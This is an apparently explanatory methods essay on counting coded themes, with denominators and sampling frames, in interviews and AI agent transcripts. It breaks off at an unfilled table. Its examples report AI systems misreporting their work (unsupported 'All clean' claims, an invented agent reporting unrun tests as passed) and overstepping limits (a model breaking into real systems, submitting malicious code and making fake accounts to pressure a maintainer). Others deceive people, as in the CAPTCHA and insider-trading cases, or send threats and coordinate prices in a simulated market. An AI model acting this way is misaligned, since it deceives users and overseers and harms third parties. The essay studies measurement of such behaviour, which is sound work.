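# Reporting coded themes with counts, denominators and uncertainty

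## What a frequency claim about coded text says

Researchers analyse text such as interviews, open survey answers, chatbot conversations or the logs of AI agents by coding it, which means labelling the passages that meet a stated definition. Each label is a code. For example, someone studying hospital patients might give the code "mentions the cost of treatment" to every answer in which a patient brings up money. A frequency claim is a statement of how often a code occurs, such as "11 of 40 patients mentioned cost".

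Methodologists call converting text to numbers "quantitizing". Here, this means writing 1 beside each patient who mentions cost and 0 beside those who do not. A theme is a larger pattern of meaning that the researcher builds from one or more codes, such as "patients treat the bill as a private failure". Some traditions of qualitative research hold that counting themes makes no sense.

### From a passage to a rate

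Coding starts with a codebook, the written definitions and decision rules that coders use to apply the codes. People who evaluate AI systems often call it a rubric. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote one for an agent that acts as an airline's customer service agent while a simulated customer presses it for exceptions. Their code applies only if a clear policy forbids what the customer wants, the customer pushes for it anyway, and the agent then gives in. An agent that cancels the wrong booking without being pressured has also broken policy, but it does not receive the code.

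Definitions tend to change once coding begins. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) looked for refusals by agents attempting hacking challenges in a cybersecurity test. A search for phrases such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were worded differently, so they wrote category definitions for a language model to apply. They then found agents that gave up and declared the challenge unsolvable, and they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this behavior. Refusal counts from before and after that change therefore measure different things.

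The researcher must also choose a unit of analysis, the thing to count. It can be a message, a task, a person, a model, or a transcript, which is the full record of one conversation or one agent run. Counting different units in the same text can give different correct figures, and a reader who mistakes one for another would be misled. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied false or unsupported statements that programming agents made to developers about their own work. They distinguished a report, the agent's complete account of its work at some point in a conversation, from a claim, a single checkable statement inside a report. Of 435 reports, 162 contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those 162, 43 contained two and another 57 contained three or more, so there were at least 319 unfaithful claims.

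For each unit, a coder then decides whether the code applies. The coder may be a person, as in the study by Yang and colleagues, where one author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. The coder may also be an LLM judge, a language model that applies the codebook in place of a person. Studies with several judges need a rule for combining their votes. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), an experiment on whether AI agents copy a cheating teammate, records a code as present when both of its judges find it. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which examines how sixty language models respond to pressure from a user, has six judges and accepts a code on three votes. A stricter voting rule lowers the count without any change in the text, so the rule is part of the definition of what the researcher counted.

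The count is the number of units the coder marked yes. The denominator is the number of units in which the coder could have recorded the code, and the rate is the count divided by the denominator. Yang and colleagues began with 500 sessions, of which 33 yielded no report. They excluded 16 of the remaining 467 reports as out of scope and left 16 unresolved, so their denominator was 435. Their count was 162, which gave a rate of 37.24%. Dividing by all 500 sessions would have given 32.4%.

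Human reading speed used to keep such counts small, but agents have changed that. Kirgis and colleagues describe how a single agent run can span thousands of actions and millions of tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Dubois and colleagues consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset, and recommend reading a sample and building automated scanners for the rest. Even the 1,452 items in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* would have taken human coders weeks to code twice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered far more text, after the discovery that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. At that scale, no person has read more than a small fraction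 of the text behind the count.

### An invented example

One example will serve throughout. It is invented, and its numbers come from no real study.

To find out whether a coding agent reports its testing honestly, a team runs it 20 times on each of 60 programming tasks, which gives 1,200 transcripts. An LLM judge checks every transcript against a codebook that includes the code "reports tests as passed that were not run". The judge flags 18 transcripts, and the team writes that the behaviour occurred in 18 of 1,200 transcripts, or 1.5%.

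Some real cases are hard to classify under the "invented" code. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line with the number of files checked (236), and announced "All clean", which that line did not establish. In another case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Read literally, the "invented" code covers neither report, because a check did run in both cases. Both reports would still give a developer false assurance. A team that wants to include them needs a wider definition, which will produce a higher count.

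The team's study can also illustrate the remaining terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | The list or pool that supplied the coded units | If the team picked its 60 tasks from a public set of 500, that set is the frame for the tasks. |
| Prevalence | A rate that describes a population | The share of all the agent's runs in ordinary use that contain the false test report is a prevalence. |
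| Cluster | A group of units that resemble each other because they share a task, prompt, run or person | The 20 runs on one task form a cluster. |
| Exclusive codes | A set of codes of which each unit receives exactly one | Every transcript is either "solved", "failed" or "cut off". |
| Multi-label codes | A set of codes of which a unit may receive none, one or several | One transcript may contain a false test report and also an edit to a forbidden file. |
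| Confidence interval | A range from a method that covers the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95% | For 18 of 1,200, a standard method that treats all runs as independent gives roughly 1% to 2.4%. |
| Calibration sample | Units that both the judge and trusted humans have coded | Two engineers code 200 of the transcripts without seeing the judge's answers. |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that the coder or judge flags | If 20 transcripts truly contain the behaviour and the judge flags 15 of these, its sensitivity is 75%. |
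| Specificity | The share of true non-cases that the coder or judge leaves unflagged | If the judge passes over 1,177 of the other 1,180 transcripts, its specificity is 99.7%. |

### Occurrence, sample and population

The team could claim from its 18 flags that the behaviour occurred, that it occurred in 18 of the 1,200 transcripts, or that the agent does this in about 1.5% of its work. Each claim needs different support, but writers switch between them within a paragraph, often without noticing.

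To claim that the behaviour occurred, the team needs one verified case and an honest account of its circumstances, but no denominator. Kirgis and colleagues tie the burden of proof to the purpose of the analysis. When the aim is to surface dangerous actions, such as a coding agent deleting a database, they say a small number of identified incidents may be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that, in the most severe case it documented, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. That one case is enough to show that the model can behave this way under those conditions.

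The circumstances matter because they determine what happened. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a famous story in which GPT-4 supposedly set out to hire a gig worker to get past a CAPTCHA and lied to the worker about being blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model. The paper also cites a study of a model that deceived its user about insider trading. That study called its single example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely such behavior is.

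Collecting more cases of a behaviour gives stronger evidence that it occurs, but doesn't show how often. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignment Bounty*, invited the public to send in examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. About 3% of submissions won an award, but that isn't the rate at which agents misbehave, because contributors went looking for misbehaviour and nobody counted the runs in which they found none.

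Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 evaluation runs. This is a claim about a sample, and it requires a complete set of units, the same codebook for every unit, and a record of the runs in which nothing happened. Leek and Peng (2015), writing in *Science*, call this kind of work descriptive analysis, a summary of the measurements in one dataset without further interpretation. *Types of Questions*, a textbook chapter that builds on their article, calls the result of a descriptive question a fact about the data. That is slightly too strong for coded text. It is a fact that the judge flagged 18 transcripts, but whether the behaviour occurred in 18 transcripts depends on how accurate the judge was.

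A claim about a wider population needs everything that the sample claim needs, and more. Leek and Peng call this step inferential because it concerns whether a pattern will hold beyond the data in hand, and they consider mistaking one type of question for another the most common failure in data analysis. *Types of Questions* calls for a representative sample for this step. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for inferring an AI model's behaviour in deployment from its behaviour in a test. Applied to the invented study, they require enough runs to separate a real difference from chance, tasks that resemble the work developers give the agent, and behaviour that carries over from these 60 tasks to others. Kaur adds that an observed rate of harm depends jointly on the model, the procedure that elicits the behaviour, the scoring rule, the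 threat model and the sampling, so "this agent misreports its tests 1.5% of the time" is at best an abbreviation of a claim that specifies all of these.

A large sample alone is not enough to support a prevalence estimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an analysis of 1,750 agent runs, more than the 1,200 in the invented example, but treats it only as directional evidence because the runs covered just 50 tasks and four models and the study was not designed to estimate prevalence.

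### What "18 of 1,200" leaves open

The most consequential gap is probably the source of the 60 tasks. The team may have taken them at random from developers' ordinary requests, or it may have chosen tasks with slow and broken test suites because these make an agent more likely to skip testing. Researchers often have good reason to choose such tasks. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what drives language models to unsanctioned behaviour, the first versions of the tests typically produced no cases, so the researchers modified the test environments until cases appeared. They acknowledge that it is unclear how well their results carry over to more natural settings. A pool can also be incomplete by accident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth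 incident.

It is also unclear how independent the 1,200 transcripts are as evidence. If the 18 flags fall on 18 different tasks, then 30% of the tasks can produce the behaviour. If all 18 come from the 20 runs on a single task, the agent shows the behaviour almost every time on that task and was never recorded showing it on the other 59. The rate per transcript is 1.5% either way. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited how agents passed programming and other tests. They judged individual attempts but compared models by task, counting a task as a violation if any attempt on it was one. By that rule, the invented result could be anything from 1 task in 60 to 18 in 60.

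The sentence also doesn't show how accurate the coding was. LLM judges can overcount. When Kirgis and colleagues searched 50 benchmark tasks for faulty ones, two LLM judges flagged 35 and 33, while the researchers' manual review found 25. The judge in the invented example may also have missed cases among the 1,182 transcripts it didn't flag.

Finally, a reader cannot tell what the 18 cases look like. A yes-or-no code gives every case the same weight. The most severe of AISI's nine runs, an attempt to plant malicious code, adds one to the count, just as each of the others does. The 18 flagged runs could all be ones in which the agent made a last small edit and did not rerun the tests, or there could be 17 of those and one in which it wrote a false test log.

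## Deciding whether to count themes at all

The figure of 18 in 1,200 leaves out how the 18 reports differed from each other. Qualitative researchers, who work mainly with interviews and field notes, have argued for decades over whether to count themes despite losing that detail. Some routinely count codes, while others think that anyone who counts a theme has misunderstood what a theme is. Their dispute is relevant to AI transcripts because some of the objections apply to any coded text. Other objections depend on how the researcher collected the text.

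### The case for counting

In *Real qualitative researchers do not count* (2001), the nursing researcher Margarete Sandelowski disputed the myths that real qualitative researchers do not count and that they cannot. Qualitative researchers use numbers to show that a problem matters and to describe the people they studied. Sandelowski argued that numbers can also aid analysis by helping researchers draw meaning from their data and test their interpretations.

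Counting is a useful test of interpretation. Someone who has read 40 interviews with patients will remember the vivid ones best, so if three patients cried about their bills, cost may seem to be the main subject of the study. If a count then shows that 11 patients mentioned cost and 29 mentioned fear of surgery, the researcher can still write about cost, but can no longer present it as what patients brought up most.

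Authors also make numerical claims without using numerals, such as "many patients resented the bill". *Quantitizing findings from qualitative studies for integration in mixed methods reviewing* (Van Grootel, Balachandran Nair and colleagues, 2020) uses an existing term, "quasi-statistics", for such claims. The writer has already judged a frequency and readers can't check that judgement, which is a strong argument for counting in these cases.

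In *On quantitizing revisited*, Onwuegbuzie (2025) argues that quantitizing, or turning codes into numbers, lets researchers combine interviews with numerical data and can reveal contradictions and irregularities they would otherwise miss. For example, a hospital that recorded codes as 1 or 0 could test whether the patients who mentioned cost also missed more appointments. Onwuegbuzie is surprised that the practice has not spread. Of 346 articles in the *Journal of Mixed Methods Research*, 55 contained the word "quantitizing" or a variant, and Onwuegbuzie takes this to mean that 15.9% discussed or used the technique to some degree. But the figure is better evidence of how widely the term is used than of how widely the technique is, because an author can turn codes into numbers without using the word, or use the word only to reject the idea.

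Content analysis is the research tradition most closely associated with counting codes. According to Morgan's *Qualitative content analysis*, mainstream content analysts once rejected the qualitative version as not quantitative enough, and critics now call it not qualitative enough. Morgan answers that a count can be a starting point for interpretation. If 29 patients mention fear of surgery and only two of them are over 70, the researcher has a reason to go back and read what the older patients talked about instead.

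Sandelowski did not think every count was an improvement, and named four pitfalls: verbal counting, overcounting, misleading counting and acontextual counting. Writing that "most" of the 40 patients feared surgery, without giving a figure, would be verbal counting. Printing the frequencies of all 60 codes when the argument uses only four would be overcounting. Reporting that "50% of the surgeons" objected would be misleading counting if the study had only two surgeons. Reporting that "11 of 40 mentioned cost" without adding that 25 of the 40 had insurance that paid for everything would be acontextual counting.

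### The judgements inside a count

In *Counting Things and People*, the sociologists Martin and Lynch (2009) argue that counting leaves more room for opinion than it appears to. Counting is simple in the abstract, they say, but someone must first decide which cases are eligible, and that decision can be difficult and contentious.

Sandelowski, Voils and Knafl made the same point about coded text in *On Quantitizing* (2009), the article that Onwuegbuzie's title refers to. As Onwuegbuzie summarises it, they questioned the assumption that counting is unequivocal and drew attention to the decisions about what to count and how. Those decisions begin before coding. The interviewer chooses the questions, and someone transcribes the speech with a particular analysis in mind. Coders then attach codes to segments of the transcript, and assign numbers to the codes afterwards.

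Researchers can get very different counts for a single code, each correct for the definition used. Suppose 11 of the 40 patients talk about money outright, three of them only to say that they never had to think about it. Another four never mention money but say things like "we sold the car that spring". A researcher who counts explicit mentions will report 11 of 40 (27.5%), one who also counts allusions will report 15 (37.5%), and one who counts only explicit worries will report eight (20%).

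Counting themes is still legitimate, but a count has every weakness of the reading behind it, and a reader needs the definition as much as the figure. Sandelowski, Voils and Knafl also outlined several ways to justify quantitizing, or turning qualitative data into numbers. One of them, which they called conditional complementarity, is a demanding standard under which quantitizing adds value only when it lets researchers answer a significant question, or test a hypothesis, that they could not have dealt with otherwise.

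### Frequency and importance

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke have a more fundamental objection to counting themes. Their 2006 article made thematic analysis, the search for patterns of meaning across a dataset, one of the most common ways of analysing interviews. In *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, Braun and Clarke (2016) argue that people who count themes treat them like diamonds scattered in sand, already there to be picked up. Braun and Clarke think a theme is more like a cake, because the researcher makes it out of the data, using skill and judgement.

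Braun and Clarke distinguish two ways of doing thematic analysis. In what they call "coding reliability" approaches, researchers settle the themes early, write a codebook, have several coders look for evidence of each theme, and treat high agreement between coders as a sign of quality. In their own approach, which they called "organic" in 2016 and now call reflexive thematic analysis, one researcher's engagement with the text shapes the codes and themes, and even the research question may change. Counting how many interviews "contain" a theme makes little sense in this approach, because the researcher may still be working out what the theme means while reading the last interview.

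They also hold that a theme's importance depends more on its relevance to the research question than on its frequency, although a theme needs some pattern across the data and a single instance is not enough. For example, 29 of the 40 patients might complain about parking, while three describe stopping their treatment because of a bill and hiding this from their doctor. If the study is about why people abandon treatment, the three accounts matter more because they bear directly on that question.

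Some of the confusion arises because researchers label topics as themes. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions*, a guide to thematic analysis, distinguishes a theme, which is built around a shared meaning, from a "domain summary", which gathers whatever people said about one subject. Braun and Clarke give "perceived outcomes for children" as an example of a domain summary. If a study asks every participant about outcomes for children, nearly all of them will have something to say, so the topic's frequency will be close to 100% and uninformative. "Mentions the cost of treatment" is also a topic, which a coder can count. "Patients treat the bill as a private failure" is an interpretation of what several patients said in different ways, and two careful readers could disagree about which patients it covers.

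Braun and Clarke's argument therefore applies most strongly to counting interpretations and much less to counting codes with fixed definitions. They concede this when they allow that a quantitative tool may have some value for coding-reliability work. If a theme must recur across at least part of the data, a reader can also reasonably ask how widely it recurs. Their position leaves open how an author who declines to give a number should answer.

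*Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* (Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues, 2025) covers research on how hospitals and other services take up new practices. Six experienced qualitative researchers spent a year listing ten misperceptions they meet in peer review, and the fourth is "Qualitative results need numbers". They argue that adding numbers doesn't make a qualitative result more rigorous. A low count can lead readers to pass over an important insight, and focusing on frequencies can distance the analyst from the participants' own perspective. They add that comparable counts require structured data collection, with the same questions for everyone, which leaves less room for participants to say something the researcher did not expect.

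Two management scholars, David Hannah and Brenda Lautsch, wrote *Counting in Qualitative Research* (2010) because reviewers and editors had asked them to count even when the two thought it would not improve the work, and they could find no publication to cite in reply. In an interview about the article, they say that they began knowing the arguments against counting better than those for it, and ended with a more balanced view. The article's subtitle offers the options of conducting a count, avoiding it and "closeting" it. The last option suggests a useful compromise, in which a researcher counts privately as a check on memory and leaves the figures out of the paper.

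Nevedal and colleagues still accept that counting can help to identify patterns that an analyst has overemphasised or overlooked, and that rating qualitative data can support comparisons across many cases. They also use counts themselves. To show that medical journals favour statistics, they searched PubMed for articles in the *BMJ* and found 303 for "qualitative research" against 7,066 for "statistics". Because the claim was about relative frequency, these counts supported it better than a quotation from a frustrated author could have.

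### When silence is not a "no"

The most damaging practical objection to counting interviews is that a 0 can mean different things, even with a simple code. Columbia University's *Quantitizing Qualitative Data*, a teaching page on mixed methods, describes the usual scheme of coding a theme as 1 or 0. If the theme is concern about cost, a 0 may stand for a patient who said cost was no concern, one who never got round to the subject, or one who was too embarrassed to raise it.

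*Reporting quantitative information in qualitative research* (Neale, Miller and West, 2014), an editorial note in the journal *Addiction*, gives an example of ten interviews. Three participants expressed a certain view, but not all of the others had an opportunity to express it because of how the conversations went. Neale and colleagues advise the researcher not to give the number in this case.

A count such as "3 of 10" can understate how many participants hold a view. The share who voice it equals the share who hold it, times the share of holders who get a chance to voice it, times the share of those who take the chance. An observed 30% is therefore consistent with 30% of participants holding the view, if all of them had the chance and took it. It is also consistent with 60% holding it, if half of them had the chance and all of those took it, or with 90%, if half had the chance and two-thirds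 of those took it.

If the researcher can tell from the transcripts who denied holding the view, the count can at least set limits on how many participants hold it. Suppose three participants expressed the view, one expressed the opposite, and the subject never came up with the other six. Assuming people meant what they said, between three and nine of the ten hold the view. That range, 30% to 90%, is too wide to be of much use.

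The objection weakens as the count rises. Neale and colleagues also describe a sample of 30 in which 27 participants spontaneously report one finding and three report another. If the two findings are compatible, the first is true of 27 to 30 participants and the second of anywhere from three to 30. Their wording for the first, "Nearly all participants highlighted X", is therefore safe. "Only a few participants identified Y" accurately describes what people volunteered, but readers may well take it to mean that few would have agreed with Y.

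Unequal opportunity to raise a theme does most harm in comparisons. Suppose two clinics each have 20 interviewed patients, 12 of whom resent their bills. The interviewer has time to reach billing with 15 patients at the first clinic but only five at the second. If those patients are typical of their clinics, nine will complain at the first and three at the second. The report will show 45% against 15%, a threefold difference that comes entirely from the length of the interviews. Dividing by the number of patients who reached the subject gives 9 of 15 and 3 of 5, or 60% at both clinics. This correction works only if patients' feelings about billing had no bearing on whether their interviews reached it. In open interviews they often do, because the people who resent a bill are the ones who bring it up.

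Coders can create a similar gap themselves. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new code while reading the 25th of 40 transcripts, and the code truly applies to 12 of the 40, spread evenly. The researcher will find about five cases in the last 16 transcripts. Unless someone rereads the first 24, they will all be counted as 0 without having been checked for the code, and the report will give "5 of 40", or 12.5%, when the true figure is 30%.

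The objection to counting no longer applies when the code had a chance to appear in every unit and a coder checked every unit for it by the same rule. A survey that asks each patient "Did the cost affect your decision?" meets the first condition. An open question put to everyone, such as "What worried you about the treatment?", meets it only for a narrower claim. The researcher may report how many patients volunteered cost as a worry, but not how many were worried about it.

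Agent transcripts often meet both conditions. In the invented study of the coding agent, the log records every command, and the judge applies one codebook to all 1,200 runs. If a log contains no test command, the agent ran no tests, and the absence can't be due to reticence or lack of time. Some runs may have ended before the agent wrote any report, so researchers have to decide whether to include them in the denominator.

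The objection applies again when a code covers something an agent may leave unsaid. Suppose the team adds the code "states that it suspects a test", and the judge finds it in 40 transcripts. The team can report that the agent stated this suspicion in 40 of 1,200 runs. It cannot conclude that the agent treated the other 1,160 as real work, just as it cannot conclude that a patient who doesn't mention money isn't worried about it.

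### The exchange over Fugard and Potts

Researchers openly disputed the assumptions behind counting themes in 2015. Funding applicants usually have to state how many people they will interview, and published advice for thematic analysis ranged from about two to over 400. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, proposed calculating the number. The researcher decides how rare a theme the study should be able to detect, how many instances of it are needed, and how high the probability of finding that many (the study's power) should be.

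In their example, a study needs 29 participants to have an 80% chance (the power) of finding at least two instances of a theme that 10% of the population would express. The method treats each interview as an independent draw with a 10% chance of containing the theme. The probability that none of the 29 interviews contains it is 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 4.7%. The probability that exactly one does is 29 × 0.1 × 0.9 to the power of 28, or about 15.2%. Subtracting both from 100% leaves 80.1%. With 28 participants, the result would be 78.5%.

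*Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?* (Sim, Saunders and colleagues, 2018) lists four replies to Fugard and Potts in the same journal, by Emmel, Hammersley, Byrne, and Braun and Clarke, and two responses from Fugard and Potts. The critics did not dispute the arithmetic. In *Themes, variables, and the limits to calculating sample size in qualitative research*, Emmel (2015) pointed out that Fugard and Potts describe a theme in four different ways and never settle on one. Emmel argued that their calculation requires a theme to be a variable that each participant either has or lacks, with a prevalence the researcher can predict. Most qualitative researchers treat such a variable as the start of an analysis and expect their idea of the theme to change during it. Emmel concluded that the tool is of little use except in very precise designs in which "theme" and "variable"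 mean the same thing.

Braun and Clarke added that a larger sample can make an analysis worse, because the researcher has less time to do justice to each interview. They report that their own students regularly develop complex analyses from samples smaller than the tool would recommend. Sim and colleagues describe a study that gives this some support, in which Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi recorded when each code first appeared in 25 interview transcripts. The first interview yielded 53% of the codes, and the first six 91%. But for the more conceptual codes, new aspects of meaning kept appearing for up to 24 interviews. Identifying a code evidently takes much less material than understanding it, and a tool that counts instances can only help plan how much material is needed to identify codes.

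Sim and colleagues also raised statistical objections. The binomial calculation assumes that participants are independent and that each is equally likely to express the theme, which is rarely true when researchers recruit through acquaintances or pick people for what they may know. They also report simulations by van Rijnsoever that show how much the choice of participants matters. In one scenario, the population held 101 codes, and an average participant had less than a 10% chance of revealing any given one. A researcher who picked people at random needed more than 1,000 of them to see every code. One who always picked someone with at least one new code needed 46, and one who always picked the most informative person needed 20. Deliberate selection is therefore a far better way to discover codes, but it makes their frequencies meaningless as estimates because the researcher chose participants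 for what they would add.

Silence also affects the tool's sample-size estimates. If 10% of people hold a view but the interviews give only half of them an occasion to express it, the chance that an interview contains the view falls to 5%. The power of a study with 29 participants then drops from 80% to 43%, and the researcher would need 59 participants to restore it.

Fugard and Potts called their tool a pragmatic aid to planning and said they did not propose it as a "ritualistic requirement". Braun and Clarke, like Hammersley, feared that funders and editors would make it a requirement anyway. The experiences of Hannah and Lautsch and of Nevedal and colleagues make that fear credible. A member of Nevedal's group received a rejection letter from a journal that objected to the small sample and doubted that the conclusions would generalise, though the study had not set out to generalise statistically.

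The method is sound and useful when a code behaves like a variable. For example, a team that wants an 80% chance of seeing at least two examples of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of agent runs needs to read 299 transcripts, provided the runs are independent. Nobody in the dispute has given a reason to doubt this sort of calculation, but some object to applying it to themes that do not yet exist when the study begins.

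### The guidance from *Addiction*

Few journals have turned this debate into instructions for authors, but an editorial note by Neale and colleagues does so. They wrote it because they had seen qualitative researchers take strong and opposing positions on numbers, which could lead reviewers to make inconsistent demands of authors. The note contains five recommendations for studies that are essentially qualitative.

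Neale and colleagues say authors should first state clearly that readers cannot infer prevalence beyond the sample. They accept that this may seem unnecessary, but note that many readers of *Addiction* are not academic researchers. The advice suits a study of 30 people whom the researcher selected for their experience. It would be too strict for a study that coded a random sample of a million conversations to estimate prevalence in the whole pool.

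The second recommendation is that authors should largely restrict raw numbers to features that they assessed for all participants in a comparable way. This is the most important of the five, because ignoring it can produce numbers that are wrong even as a description of the sample.

Thirdly, authors should avoid percentages unless the sample is larger than about 50. The editorial gives no derivation for that threshold, and the words "or thereabouts" suggest it is a convention. Each person accounts for ten percentage points in a sample of ten, but only two in a sample of 50. With ten participants, one more person mentioning a theme turns 30% into 40%. A percentage printed alone also hides how small the sample was, while "3 of 10" shows it, so it is good practice to print the count and the total beside a percentage in larger samples too. The threshold refers to participants, so a researcher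 who divides 12 interviews into 600 coded passages still has a sample of 12 people.

In their last two recommendations, Neale and colleagues ask authors not to use terms with a specific quantitative meaning, such as "majority", "minority" or "most", without justifying them, and expect that such terms will rarely be appropriate. They consider looser terms such as "a few", "several" or "many" often preferable when an author needs to indicate frequency, again with an explicit justification.

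This part of the guidance is less convincing. A loose word avoids the false precision of a number, but it can mislead in the same way. If only four of ten participants had the chance to express a view, readers can misread "a few participants thought so" just as they can misread "three of ten thought so". Neale and colleagues seem to recognise this, since elsewhere in the note they warn against even alluding to frequency when participants did not all get the same questions. When every participant did get the same question, the number is shorter and easier to check than the word.

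### "Most", "many" and "some"

Van Grootel and colleagues had to turn words into numbers when they combined 26 qualitative studies of why women do or do not stop smoking during pregnancy with quantitative research. The qualitative studies seldom gave usable numbers, so the team collected phrases that contained a "vague quantifier" and assigned a correlation to each. They coded "Several women mentioned stress as a barrier" as a small effect, with a correlation of 0.19, and a sentence about the "important role" of partners as a medium effect, with a correlation of 0.23. They then took the median for each study and calculated an average across studies. For the link between psychological well-being and giving up smoking, this gave a correlation of 0.23 with a variance of 0.003.

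The team chose these values through discussion, so they are not evidence of what the original authors meant or how readers understand the words. "Several women" could be three of eight or five of 60. The procedure also uses how many women mentioned stress to estimate how strongly stress affects smoking. These can differ widely, because a factor that few women mention may be decisive for those few. Van Grootel and colleagues present the method as a pilot. If the 26 studies had included their counts, a reviewer would at least have known how many women each phrase referred to.

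"Most" is more precise than "many", but out of 30 cases it can still mean anything from 16 to 29. "Some" has almost no logical upper limit, although a reader will probably assume that an author who knew of 25 cases in 30 would have chosen a stronger word. Words such as "rare" or "typical" also depend on what the reader expected. If an agent gives a false test report in 1.5% of runs, a company that runs it 10,000 times a day would receive 150 such reports daily. The company may find that rate alarming, while a researcher may consider it rare.

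The simplest solution is to put the number beside the word, as in "most participants (22 of 30)". The sentence remains readable, and readers who disagree with the word can see the count behind it. Authors who have good reason to leave out individual counts can instead define their terms in the methods section, for instance "a few" as two to five of 30 participants and "many" as 15 or more. They should fix these definitions before writing up the results, so that they don't use "many" for 11 participants when they favour a theme and "some" for 12 when they don't.

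### Choosing by research question

Whether to count depends first on what the study is trying to find out, and then on whether the material allows it.

| Research question | Should the researcher count? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this occur, or is it more frequent in one group than in another? | Yes, if every unit offered an occasion for the code and a coder checked every unit by the same rule | The count, the denominator and the definition of the code |
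| How many people hold this view? | Only if the researcher put the same question to all of them | The answers, including refusals; otherwise, that some participants raised the view and that the rest had no question about it |
| Does this ever happen, and what forms does it take? | A rate is unnecessary | Verified cases and their circumstances |
| What does this experience mean to people, or how does it come about? | Not the themes, though counts of simpler codes may help to check them | An interpretation, with enough of the text for readers to judge it |

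A single project may need more than one row. The team with the coding agent must count how often the agent reports tests it did not run. To find out how those reports come about, the team has to read the 18 transcripts closely, and a theme found this way, such as "the agent treats an earlier success as still valid", needs no percentage. If the team later wants to know how common that pattern is, it must turn the theme into a code with a written definition and then go back over every transcript.

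Sometimes a research question requires a count that the interviews cannot support. The researcher can then drop the frequency claim or collect better data. One way to collect better data is to keep the conversation open until the last five minutes and then ask everyone the same few questions. This produces comparable answers and loses little of the freedom that Nevedal and colleagues want to protect.

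An author can also tell which row a study belongs to by deleting every expression of frequency from the draft findings, such as "most", "often", "rarely", "a common theme" and "typically". If the findings still make their point, the study did not need to count. Any finding that no longer makes its point was a frequency claim, and the author should either give a number or narrow the claim.

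## Stating the sampling frame and the denominator

A researcher who has good reason to count a code must also say what the count is out of. In "18 of 1,200", the 1,200 depends on which runs the team chose to collect, keep and code. Readers who don't know those choices can't tell what the 1.5% describes.

### From everything logged to everything coded

These choices are easiest to report in the order in which they narrow the material. The first is the population that the claim is about, such as all the work that developers give the coding agent. The next is the sampling frame, here the public set of 500 programming tasks. If those tasks are tidier than developers' real requests, the result will describe tidy tasks, however many runs the team does.

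The team should then say how it drew its 60 tasks. A random draw supports a claim about all 500, while picking the 60 with the slowest test suites supports a claim about little beyond tasks with slow test suites.

Exclusions come next, each with a count and a reason. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis of hacking challenges, but they note that whether to exclude such logs depends on the goal. Incomplete runs are often not a random subset, because an agent tends to run out of time on the tasks it finds hardest. These may also be the tasks on which it skips the tests.

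Excluding tasks can change a result a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 agents on 50 airline tasks and found 25 of the tasks to be faulty. The estimated chance that an agent would pass a task five times out of five averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Leaving out a task with a wrong answer key is reasonable, and the LLM judges checked for faults without access to the pass or fail results. However, the researchers developed their rubric by looking at tasks that almost every agent had failed, so it was probably better at finding tasks that were unfairly hard than tasks that were unfairly easy. Readers of such a result need the rates before and after the exclusion, and the rule for excluding tasks.

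The last two choices are the unit of analysis and the definition of an eligible unit, meaning one in which the coder could have recorded the code. The whole path then fits in a short table, much like the flow diagrams that medical trials publish for their patients. With some invented losses, the team's table might look like this:

| Stage | Number remaining | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the public set | 500 tasks | |
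| Tasks drawn at random | 60 tasks | 440 tasks not drawn |
| Runs started, 20 per task | 1,200 runs | |
| Runs that ended with a report | 1,152 runs | 48 runs that hit the time limit first |
| Runs whose report mentions the tests | 900 runs | 252 runs whose report says nothing about tests |
| Runs that the judge flagged | 18 runs | |

The 18 flagged runs are 1.5% of the runs started, 1.6% of the runs that produced a report, and 2% of the runs whose report mentions the tests. All three percentages are correct, and a reader with the table can calculate whichever one they need.

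### One set of codes, three rates

The choice of unit can make a much larger difference. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied emails between language-model agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market maintained by Andon Labs. Usually four agents run competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and is scored on its own profit. Agents can also transfer money or products to each other. The instructions are to run the business profitably, and they neither encourage nor forbid deception.

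The researchers excluded rounds in which agents competed in teams. The remaining sample had 20 simulations with 13 models, 79 agent-runs (one model running one business in one simulation) and 2,583 emails. They called an email misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim, or an attempt to coordinate retail prices or divide up customers. An LLM judge classified each email, and a program checked its factual claims against the simulator's records.

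| Unit | Units with misaligned email | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
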